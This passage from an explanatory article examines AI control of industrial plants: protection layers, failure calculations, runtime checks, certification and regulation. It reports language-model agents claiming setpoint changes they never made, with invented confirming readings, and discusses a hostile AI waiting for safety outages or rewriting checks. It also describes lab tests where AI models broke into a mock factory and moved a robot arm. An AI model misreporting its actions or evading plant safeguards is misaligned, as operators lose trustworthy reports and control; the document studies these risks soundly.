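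Other claims are even less well established. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him for warning that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Even if true, the allegations would show that the robots were hazardous, but not that they had injured anyone.

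There appears to be no public count of injuries from humanoids at work, and even a record with no injuries would not yet be strong evidence that they are safe. Agility's Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours, one of the largest totals any humanoid maker has published. That equals about 32 people working full time for a year. A group of that size in American private industry would have slightly less than one recordable injury or illness a year on average, so a year with none would not be surprising. Most of Digit's hours also came from models that had to stay behind barriers, so they provide little evidence about how safe it is to work beside one.

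## What stops a wrong command from becoming an accident?

A wrong command causes an accident only if every safeguard that could have stopped it also fails. Hazardous plants have several safeguards, which engineers call protection layers, and each should be able to stop the accident by itself. Some rely on software, while others are mechanical devices that no software can command. These layers protect well against an AI's mistakes as long as the AI cannot influence them. Plants also have obstacles that nobody designed as safeguards, such as old controllers and hand-turned valves, but ordinary modernisation is removing many of them.

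### From the controller to the relief valve

Suppose an AI controls the steam that heats a closed tank of liquid. The tank normally runs at a pressure of 6 bar and can safely hold 10. If the AI opens the steam valve too far, the liquid boils faster and the pressure climbs.

The innermost layer is a limit in the controller, which might block any command to open the steam valve beyond 60%. This stops absurd commands, but a permitted command can still be wrong for the situation. In one simulation by Vyas and Mercangöz, an AI agent lowered the target level of a leaking drum. The command was valid, but it made the plant draw off even more liquid. An automatic trip stopped the plant about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with about 36 minutes when no agent intervened.

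If the pressure reaches 7.5 bar, an alarm sounds and an operator can shut off the steam. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, cites industry guidance that safety alarms should be independent of the process control system and each have a simple written response.

At 9 bar, the safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts the process down automatically. It has its own pressure sensor, logic unit and shut-off valve, and is used only to bring the process to a safe state. It needs a separate valve because the steam valve may have jammed open and be unable to respond to a correct command. This kind of shutdown is called a trip, and it happens after the process has crossed a limit. An SIS may also include interlocks, which block dangerous actions before they happen. HSE advises that a trip should normally stay in force until someone resets it, so that the plant can't restart under the same dangerous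 conditions.

The last device is a relief valve. A spring holds a disc over an opening in the tank. If the opening is 20 square centimetres, a pressure of 10 bar pushes on the disc with 2,000 newtons. An engineer sets the spring to push back with the same force, so any higher pressure lifts the disc and lets vapour escape. The valve needs no sensor, electricity or program, so an AI can't order it to stay shut. But a maintenance worker can set the spring wrongly or fit a valve that is too small. *Reliability Under Pressure* (Drennen and Classen, 2018) warns that safety studies should count on a relief valve only if it is designed, installed and maintained correctly.

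A relief valve protects the vessel, but not necessarily the people around it. At Texas City in 2005, the relief valves opened as pressure rose in the overfilled tower. The liquid they released flowed into a stack open to the air and spilled over the top, and the vapour exploded.

### How often does a layer fail?

A safeguard may sit idle for years, so engineers rate it by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it will fail when needed. A relief valve with a PFD of 0.01 fails, on average, once in every 100 times the pressure reaches the valve's limit.

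Hidden faults cause many of these failures. A shut-off valve that has stood open for a year may have seized, and nobody will know until something tries to close it. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the chance of such a fault keeps growing until a test reveals it. For a simple device, the average works out as

average PFD ≈ hidden faults per year × years between tests ÷ 2

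If a valve seizes once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01. If they test it only every five years, the PFD rises to 0.05.

Safety standards divide automatic safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). According to a summary of the standard IEC 61511 by the instrument maker PR electronics, SIL 1 covers a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0.1 and 0.01. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 covers 0.0001 to 0.00001. A PFD of 0.01 is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

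People are less reliable than this. HSE estimates that an operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, and that exceptional care can reduce this to 1 in 100 at best. It also doesn't let a company claim that an ordinary control system, one not built to safety standards, fails less often than 0.00001 times per hour, or about once every 11 years.

### A worked calculation

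In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply that by the PFD of each layer that could stop the accident. The method spread after a 2001 book that grew out of an American Institute of Chemical Engineers conference.

Suppose the AI controlling the steam gives one dangerously wrong command in ten years, which is close to HSE's limit for an ordinary control system. The operator has a PFD of 0.1, and the SIS and the relief valve have 0.01 each:

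0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

This is one accident per million years. The other rows of the table show what happens if the AI makes more errors or gains influence over other layers.

| Situation | Wrong commands per year | Operator | SIS | Relief valve | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only controls the steam | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| It errs ten times as often | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 years |
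| It also handles the alarms | 1 | lost | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| It can also alter the SIS | 1 | lost | lost | 0.01 | 1 in 100 years |

The third row omits the operator's layer because an AI that misjudges the pressure may also decide that no alarm is necessary. By the same reasoning, AIChE's reference table gives an ordinary control system a PFD of 0.1 as a protection layer only if that system did not help cause the problem.

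Making the AI ten times less accurate made accidents ten times more frequent, while giving it influence over two more layers made them 1,000 times more frequent. To get back to one accident per million years, an AI with that much influence could make only one dangerous error in 10,000 years, and no realistic test could show that it was that reliable. Even a very accurate AI can therefore be dangerous if it controls all the layers. Keeping the AI away from the alarms and the safety instrumented system (SIS) is much easier than proving such reliability, and a plant can safely use a fairly error-prone AI if its other layers are independent.

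### What does the calculation assume?

The calculation assumes the layers fail independently. If they do, the SIS and the relief valve fail together once in 10,000 demands. But suppose one demand in 1,000 comes when both are out of order because the same contractor skipped both inspections. They would then fail together about 11 times as often as calculated.

Each safeguard also works only against certain accidents. If the AI wrongly opens a drain and empties acid onto the floor, the pressure doesn't rise, so the relief valve doesn't open. A low wall around the tank, called a bund, would help with the spill but not with an explosion. But the calculation is pessimistic in assuming that every wrong command would cause an accident if nothing stopped it.

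HSE uses PFDs for safety systems that have to act no more than once a year. If an AI made a dangerous error every week, the safety system would have to work almost continuously, and the multiplication would not be valid.

The figures also assume that failures happen by chance. An SIS with a PFD of 0.01 may be out of order for a few days a year, and a random error is unlikely to happen on one of those days. An attacker, or an AI that meant to cause harm, could wait for an outage or cause one. The calculation therefore estimates the risk of handing control to an error-prone AI much better than the risk from a hostile one.

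Even without AI, companies often do these calculations badly. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined studies that fuel depots had submitted to HSE. Most used some data that were inappropriate or highly uncertain. Some divided one human error into several steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent. If two workers each have a 0.1 chance of missing a full tank, multiplying gives a 0.01 chance that both miss it, but if both rely on the same broken gauge, the second check adds almost no protection.

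### Layers that failed and layers that held

HSE received those studies because of an explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, in December 2005. A tank was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck at about two-thirds full. The control room's alarms used the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch near the top should have stopped the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The petrol overflowed, and the explosion injured 43 people.

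The gauge and the switch were separate devices, but they were not fully independent because both relied on the same organisation for maintenance. HSE lists maintenance procedures and staff, along with power supplies and wiring, among the things that protection layers may share. A company that had one AI schedule the inspections for every layer would add another shared dependency, even if that AI could not send commands.

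An attack in 2017 showed that a safety instrumented system (SIS) can be altered remotely. Intruders put malicious software, which researchers named Triton, into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key that would have blocked the reprogramming, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The intruders' code happened to fail one of the controllers' internal checks, and the controllers shut the plant down safely. People carried out this attack, but an AI with the same access could make the same changes unless the key was set to block them.

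### Checking each command before it acts

Most protection layers act only after the process has started to go wrong. A runtime check examines each command before it reaches the equipment and can block or change it.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) tested such a check at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, on a real plant that dries air for industrial dry rooms. Language-model agents had to raise the temperature or the humidity by changing a setpoint. Fixed code checked whether the agent was allowed to change that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently taken over. It also limited the size and frequency of changes. The code refused 25 of the agents' 61 commands, including 15 for a setpoint that was off limits and nine that would have exceeded the total change allowed. The agents still reached their target in 12 of 14 runs.

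The 25 refusals overstate the number of accidents prevented. Joo and Kim did not tell the agents which setpoint they could change, so the agents had to find out by trying. Eleven refusals concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting. The test still shows that the limits held regardless of why an agent tried to exceed them.

The agents' own reports were less dependable. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes they had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it sent no commands, and for four of them it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the change. An operator who wants to know what an AI has done should therefore read the checking code's log rather than rely on the AI's account.

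A check can also be too strict. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a language model change the setpoints of a simulated distillation column every five minutes, with a gate that could block each change. Of the gate's 590 interventions, 534 came in cases where the intended operating point was exactly on a safety limit. The gate made good operation impossible in those cases, and a plant manager would be tempted to switch it off. Engineers can avoid this by leaving a margin between the normal operating point and the limit.

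**Mathematical limits.** Some checks come with a proof that the system will stay within its limits, provided that certain assumptions hold. Suppose a water tank is 4 metres high and its inlet valve takes five minutes to close. If the water rises by at most 2 centimetres a minute, closing the valve adds at most 10 centimetres. The check calculates

margin = 4 − (level + 0.1)

and starts closing the valve before the margin falls below zero, that is, by the time the level reaches 3.9 metres. The AI can do anything it likes below that level. The check doesn't need to know why the AI wants more water, only that closing the valve would still prevent an overflow.

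Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, applied this idea to a modified F-16 fighter jet. Their software repeatedly predicts whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, would still keep the aircraft within its limits. It then blends two commands:

command sent = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The pilot has full control when the aircraft is far from any limit, and a backup system gradually takes over as the aircraft approaches one. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, the aircraft stayed within its limits on altitude, acceleration and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

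In the flights, the software supervised a human pilot rather than an AI, but the method uses only the command and the state of the aircraft, so it should work for either. It is harder to apply to a chemical plant. The software needs an accurate model of the system and a backup action that is always safe, and a glass furnace or a power grid may have no single such action. Another approach builds the limits into the AI itself. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, trained a neural network together with its safety constraints, so that it needs no separate filter. They have tested it only in simulation, and engineers must still supply a valid description of what is safe.

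A proof doesn't protect against a false sensor reading. If the tank's sensor reads 20 centimetres too low, the water reaches the rim while the check still calculates a margin of 10 centimetres. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly warns that a safety filter may fail together with the AI it supervises if both receive the same corrupted camera images. A runtime check therefore needs its own sensor to count as a separate layer. Even then, the check is software, so an AI with the ability to rewrite it could remove it.

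### Barriers that nobody designed

One depot that Chambers and colleagues reviewed received fuel by ship. Workers read each tank's level from a gauge on the tank. If the level rose too high, a hard-wired alarm sounded in the control room and on the jetty, and people then asked the ship to stop pumping and closed the valves. An AI connected to the depot's computers could not have read the levels or moved the valves, though nobody designed the depot to keep AI out.

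**Manual valves** have to be turned by hand, so software cannot operate them. An AI could still ask a worker to turn one, and a worker used to following its advice might agree. Owners remove this barrier when they fit motors to save labour or to respond faster. Capable robots could eventually remove it too, but current ones would struggle with a stiff valve in an unfamiliar place. Safety is also a reason to automate, since people respond wrongly about one time in ten. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, investigators called for dependable systems to prevent overfilling. Such a system can run on its own wiring without a network connection, which makes the depot safer without giving AI access to it.

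**Missing sensors** block some tasks, because no model can correct a quantity that it can't measure or infer. Cheaper instruments and local processing are reducing this obstacle. In *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* (2026), analysing data beside the machines cut network traffic by 86.8%, enough for the same link to serve about 7.5 times as many sensors. Companies also use "virtual sensors", models that estimate an unmeasured quantity from other readings. These are useful for routine control but a poor basis for a safety layer, because any error in those readings carries over to the estimate.

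**Old equipment** blocks AI only if it has no digital connection. HSE notes that some plants may still use controls that run entirely on compressed air. Software can't reach those without new hardware. Older digital equipment mostly causes delay. CISA and its partners mention that it lacks standard data formats and computing power, but engineers can work around this by adding a newer computer beside it. Old networked controllers can even be easier to misuse, because many accept commands without checking who sent them. Industrial equipment often lasts for decades, so replacement removes this barrier slowly.

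**Proprietary protocols** are a weaker obstacle. Each manufacturer's controllers may use a different language, but a single translator is enough for every AI program in the plant. In *A Kafka-Centric Communication Fabric*, Gu, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2026) describe one that their company, Liveline Technologies, uses in several factories. It reads data from the controllers through a common industrial standard called OPC UA, passes the data to other programs, and sends new setpoints back to the controllers.

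**Speed** is a firm barrier for a large model in a distant data centre. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* puts most industrial control loops at 10 to 100 milliseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a data centre 1,500 kilometres away adds at least 15 milliseconds to each exchange before the model computes anything. That is already too slow for a 10-millisecond loop, and no improvement in AI can shorten it. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, calls real-time response the dominant practical constraint.

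Slower decisions can also come too late. Vyas and Mercangöz paused their simulated plant while the AI was working. Average decision times ranged from 8 to 405 seconds, depending on the model and the type of check. In the fastest-moving fault, the plant stopped itself about 415 seconds after a pump failed. Detecting that kind of failure took two minutes in a separate test. Without the pause, the plant would probably have stopped before the AI acted when using the slowest combination of model and check. Faster computers would help, since some of these models ran on the researchers' own machines.

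Small models beside the equipment avoid most of this delay. *Seamless Deployment of Machine Learning Inference at the Far Edge* reports answers in under a millisecond, but for detecting anomalies, not controlling machines. A slow model can also do a great deal by setting targets for a fast controller. In Liveline's factories, the PLCs run on a cycle of milliseconds, and the AI is designed to adjust their setpoints every one to two seconds, though the company has not fully measured that interval. Vyas and colleagues recommend a similar division for recovering from faults, in which conventional controllers keep regulating the process and the language model changes a few of their targets.

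The speed of a plant's control loops also doesn't protect it from an AI that can edit the program on its programmable logic controller (PLC). The AI might take ten minutes to write a harmful change, but the PLC would then run it hundreds of times a second.

### What the joint guidance advises

As these accidental barriers disappear, plants need deliberate ones. For example, CISA and its partners recommend letting data flow only out of the control systems, and summaries can pass through a storage area that staff audit. An AI that receives the data can still give bad advice, but it can't move a valve, and anyone who takes it over gains no route to the controllers.

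The agencies want people to stay involved when AI does control equipment. If an AI updates control logic, for example, the plant should add safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or points where a person has to step in. They also advise recording the AI's actions under its own identity. Otherwise, investigators might not be able to tell whether a setpoint change came from the AI or from the operator whose account it used.

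Their other main recommendation is that every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before this happens. Contracts should let the operator disable AI features, and buyers should ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection. The plant's emergency procedures should cover a failed AI just as they cover a failed pump. Staff also need to practise the switch so they keep the skills for it.

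Liveline's system follows part of this advice. The AI that adjusts the machines runs inside the factory, the cloud receives only a copy of the data, and production continues if the internet connection fails. But the AI has standing access to the controllers, which it needs to adjust them. All its commands pass through the one translator, so they are easy to record and inspect, but the translator is also a valuable target. Gu and colleagues keep the safety interlocks in the PLCs, and the AI can only change setpoints within the limits stored there. This protection works as long as the translator can't be used to change the PLCs' programs.

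## What do safety standards and law let AI control?

Safety standards and law mainly restrict the use of AI as a safeguard, and few rules forbid a company from letting AI run a machine. For example, a learned model can adjust the steam to a tank fairly freely if a conventional shutdown system can stop the process. To use the model as the shutdown system, the company needs evidence that few developers can supply. Suppliers can also avoid the strictest European rules if their product only advises people or improves efficiency, though it is not always clear which products qualify.

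### Why a learned model is hard to certify

The main standard for electronic safety systems is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Standards such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars adapt it to particular industries. Engineers can estimate hardware failure rates from past records because hardware wears out at random. But a software flaw causes the same failure whenever the same conditions return, so IEC 61508 requires evidence about how people built the software. Engineers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test the code against the requirements.

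A neural network is difficult to check against a written requirement. Suppose a factory wants to stop a saw whenever a hand comes near the blade. With a light beam, the requirement is simply to cut the power if anything interrupts the beam. With a camera and a neural network, nobody can write down every pattern of pixels that shows a hand, so the training images serve as the specification. No line of code deals with gloved hands, and testing every line proves little, because the network runs the same code for a hand as for a plank. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at every safety integrity level above the lowest, SIL 1.

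### How much testing would be enough?

A developer who can't show from the design that a model is safe has to rely more on testing. If failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system failing at that rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05, so *T* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

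Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, of operation without a failure. That is the lowest failure rate HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system. Safety functions that work continuously must have a lower rate.

| Dangerous failures, at most | Needed for | Failure-free hours | Time with 100 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | SIL 1 | 300,000 | 4 months |
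| 1 in 1 million hours | SIL 2 | 3 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | SIL 3 | 30 million | 34 years |

A single failure during the first of these tests would raise the requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000. Retraining the model can invalidate the earlier hours, because the new version may fail where the old one did not. The hours also count only if the test conditions resemble those of real use. Even if the model had no dangerous failures in four years of operation at Yokkaichi (about 35,000 hours), this would support only a claim of less than one dangerous failure in about 11,700 hours, or 16 months.

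Conventional safety software rarely undergoes tests this long either. It can pass with less testing because engineers also have evidence from its design.

A safeguard that acts only occasionally is much easier to test, because engineers can create the situations it must respond to. About 300 successes in a row support a failure probability below 1 in 100. A developer could stage 300 approaches to a saw in a week, but the results would be good evidence only if those approaches varied in lighting, clothing and angle as much as real ones do.

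### Standards for AI in safety functions

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers develop safety functions. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology doesn't fully meet those standards, but engineers can identify extra methods to compensate. For Class III technology, nobody has yet identified adequate methods.

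A separate scale describes how a system uses the AI:

- Level A: the AI is part of the working safety function, either making its decisions or doing a supporting job such as diagnosis.
- Level B: the AI helps engineers develop the safety function.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect safety indirectly, for instance by making the safety function act more often.
- Level D: the AI is separated well enough that it can't affect safety.

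The AI at Yokkaichi would probably be Class II at level C, because it adjusts valves while conventional interlocks protect the column. The same neural network would face much stricter scrutiny at level A.

TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements, according to the certification company Nemko. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will set them. The project description for the planned German edition, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, says engineers should use it with existing functional-safety standards, so following it won't exempt them from IEC 61508. The comment period on a draft of its worked examples closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project record. Experts still have to settle how much evidence is enough for a large neural network, and how much of that evidence a developer must produce again after retraining.

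### Machinery in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. It allows AI in safety functions but requires an outside assessment for six categories of product, as the European Parliament summarises. Two of these categories cover safety components and built-in safety systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". For example, a manufacturer that follows the official standards can assess its own conventional sensor for detecting people, but an independent body must assess a sensor that uses self-evolving machine learning to do the same job.

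The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". An obvious reading covers only models that keep learning after installation. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek sells assessments and would benefit from this broader reading, but its argument has some merit because a model can be hard to predict even if it has stopped learning. On the narrower reading, a manufacturer could avoid compulsory outside assessment by freezing the model before sale.

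The regulation also limits self-evolving control systems that aren't safeguards. They must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where the software performs a safety function, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. No control system may change its own safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. For instance, a robot may not learn to raise its own speed limit near people. The regulation doesn't cover cars, high-voltage switchgear or transformers, nor does it cover nuclear machinery where compliance could undermine nuclear safety.

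Machinery was also due to come under the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, such as risk management, good training data, logging and human oversight. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the law so that these requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

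| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for safety components in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the change followed sustained industry lobbying and left the Machinery Regulation with no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The regulation does have some, in its limits on self-evolving systems, but these barely cover training data or quality management. The AI Act's requirements for machinery had not yet taken effect, so workers haven't lost existing protection, but they could lose protection if the Commission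 writes weaker requirements or misses its deadline. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the changes would help innovation "without lowering the bar on safety", according to ITPro's *‘This closes a gap that has caused real uncertainty in the market’*.

### When is AI in a power grid "high-risk"?

The AI Act still applies directly to critical infrastructure, but only to safety components. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, lists three conditions for AI to count as high-risk. The AI must be intended as a safety component, it must be used to manage or operate certain infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of electricity or water, and a government must have designated the operator as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at a large utility but not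 at a small one. Systems in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them.

The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, optimisation or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. It is unclear whether an AI that controls the steam to a pressurised tank for efficiency would still count. A wrong command would raise the pressure, but a separate shutdown system should stop the process before anyone is hurt. A supplier could argue that the shutdown system removes the danger, and a regulator could reply that the AI endangers people whenever that system is out of order.

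In the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, whether an AI counts as high-risk depends heavily on whether it only advises. An AI that warns a grid control centre of a coming outage isn't high-risk, partly because operators decide what to do and a false warning doesn't itself cause an outage. But a missing warning can be much worse than a false one, as it was in the 2003 blackout. The Commission reasons that such an AI is only one precaution among several, which is true only while operators have other ways to notice trouble and still use them.

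AI that only gives advice can still be classed as high-risk. In the Commission's examples, AI that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns is high-risk, but AI that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check is not. Two suppliers could therefore sell almost the same model under different descriptions, with only one classed as high-risk. The Omnibus adds to this problem because the provider determines a system's intended purpose.

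Suppliers have a commercial reason to sell AI that only gives advice, since they can avoid the cost of compliance. But customers can save labour by letting the AI act on its own, as Google did with its data-centre cooling and Evonik plans to do. Without rewiring anything, a plant can in practice hand control to an AI that is still officially advisory. Operators might first check every recommendation, then approve them in batches, and finally let each one take effect unless somebody objects within a minute.

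Under the AI Act, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's legal duties. The original supplier normally has to help, for example by handing over documentation. Under the Omnibus, the supplier doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that customers must not make the system high-risk. A plant owner who ignored that restriction could become responsible for a system without access to the information needed to show that it is safe.

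### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

The EU Machinery Regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland. For Great Britain, ministers proposed legislation in June 2026 to keep accepting machinery with the EU's CE safety marking, according to IPAF's *UK Moves to Support Transition to New EU Machinery Regulation*. The UK Government also intends to introduce measures similar to the EU's. It expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk under the AI rules, according to a question quoted in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Machinery AI is high-risk only if the product needs an outside assessment, so that number could rise if regulators adopt Intertek's reading.

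British workplace law is less specific. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", whatever technology they use. If a learned safeguard eventually proved safer at a reasonable cost, an employer might have to justify not using it. Nuclear operators must make a detailed safety case to the regulator, so they would have to justify any AI that could affect a reactor's safety.

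The United States has no general law on AI in machinery. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the power grid mandatory. These standards restrict electronic access to important control systems and require certified people in real-time control positions, but they don't prohibit those people from using AI. Nuclear rules are stricter and have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been rewriting its rules since a presidential order in 2025. For robots, the workplace safety agency OSHA has no dedicated standard and relies on general duties, such as guarding dangerous machines.

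China's rules for power control systems, revised in 2024, require one-way isolation devices between the networks that control equipment and those used for management. This requirement is a stronger barrier to AI in a distant data centre than anything in the AI Act, because it restricts the connection whatever the AI is for. The rules don't stop a utility from running AI inside the control network. In China, as in the United States, only people with an operator's licence may operate a nuclear plant's control systems. China's robot safety standards have largely followed the international ones.

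### Robots beside people

ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. The new edition incorporates an earlier document that limits how hard a robot may press or strike different parts of the body. It also replaces the term "cobot", meaning a robot designed to work beside people, with "collaborative applications", according to the website Humanoid Liability. The change is sensible because safety depends on the whole job. A slow, light arm may be safe when carrying a sponge but not a knife.

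ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, doesn't require a programmer to write every movement. A foundation model can direct a robot arm if separate safety functions limit the arm's speed and force and can stop it. A humanoid is much harder to make safe this way because it may fall when it loses power. BSI, Britain's standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, and that the one for personal-care robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

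A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, according to ISO. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright, but only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out homes, explosive atmospheres, and loads such as acid or molten metal. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

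Work on the safety standard for humanoid robots began in July 2025 and should take three years, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. Manufacturers are already shipping humanoids in large numbers, and many companies will have bought them before the standard exists. The European Commission wants to cut the average time for writing European standards from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026), which would still be slow given the current growth in shipments.

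### Safer than people, or not yet proven?

Supporters of industrial AI, such as Honeywell's Russ Ford, think it is ready for more authority, and they have a reasonable complaint about the rules. An AI that failed to respond correctly to 1 alarm in 50 would fail a fifth as often as HSE's typical operator, and about 150 varied tests without a failure would support that figure. If certification takes years, people may die in accidents that the AI would have prevented.

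Safety engineers answer that a model can perform well on average and still have a serious weakness. It may detect almost everyone in its tests but miss anyone kneeling, whom a human would easily spot, and every factory that bought the model would have the same weakness. Once a company trusts the AI, it may remove the machine guard or the employee that used to protect people from such errors, so the AI has to be reliable enough to replace them.

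The case for waiting is therefore strongest when AI would replace an existing safeguard. If AI is only an extra safeguard, the company can get much of the benefit without relying on it, provided that false alarms don't cause dangerous stops and workers don't become careless. The trade unions' article imagines a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a pedestrian. The driver brakes just in time, but a driver who had come to depend on the system might not brake soon enough.

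Running an AI alongside existing safeguards also produces the missing evidence. If 1,000 forklifts each had one near-collision a week, a developer could compare the AI's decisions with what happened in 52,000 cases a year. This works for frequent events in which the right response is clear afterwards, but not for a dangerous pressure rise that happens at a plant once in ten years. Even 1,000 similar plants would supply only about 100 cases a year, and few companies have that many.

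## Could an AI take control of equipment it was not given?

In laboratory tests, AI models have broken into industrial control systems and moved real equipment, though people had to approve each dangerous step. Outside the laboratory, attackers already use AI to find and probe industrial controllers, but investigators have not publicly blamed AI for the physical damage that utilities suffered in 2026. Stopping a plant for an afternoon is much easier than running it, and keeping control when the owners try to regain it is harder still.

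Nearly all the evidence concerns people who use AI as a tool. An AI acting against people's wishes would need the same skills, and would also have to find its own computers, accounts and way into the equipment.

### Eight objectives in a test plant

On 6 October 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a large technology contractor to the US government, published tests in which AI models attacked a mock factory in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. The laboratory had no link to outside networks and held hundreds of devices, including real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robot arm. Its network had separate zones for office computers and production, as a working factory's does. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the company used two leading models, which it did not name, and gave them the boundaries of the network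 and general directions, but no technical documents.

The models met all eight objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*. In another, a model found the robot arm, gained administrator rights and moved the arm. The models had to wait for a person's approval before they exploited a weakness or caused a physical effect, but this requirement doesn't show that they needed help.

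The models could also recover from mistakes. One tried to take over the control room's screens but altered the wrong version of the display. It noticed that nothing had changed, found the version in use and succeeded. It also discovered that a single gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, including every PLC it had identified. The model pointed out that anyone who captured that gateway could send commands to the controllers and show the operators false readings at the same time. However, Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* cautions that the test did not prove that false readings would deceive a real operator.

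Little of this required new methods. The models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands, as a skilled engineer could. But they were faster, since the same work used to take several specialists days.

Firewalls, separated networks and security software on individual computers delayed some of the models' actions and blocked others. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a motor set to local control did not respond to a remote start command. The models often found another route. But software has no route to a setting like the motor's if only a person standing at the machine can change it.

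Booz Allen built the plant and chose the objectives, and nobody has yet replicated the results independently. Even if the eight objectives had been a random sample of possible targets, eight successes out of eight would support only a success rate above about 69%, at 95% confidence. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells a product that lures attacking AI away from real systems, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*. This is a reason for a second laboratory to repeat the tests, though the basic result is plausible because the methods were ordinary.

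### Plans that work in a simulator

Getting into a control system achieves little if the attacker doesn't know what to do there. In October 2026, Frenos, another company that sells industrial security, tested whether AI models could plan an attack. It told ten models about the target, the access they already had, the actions available and the goal. Each model had to arrange the actions into a plan, and the researchers checked whether the plan would reach the goal in a simulated environment.

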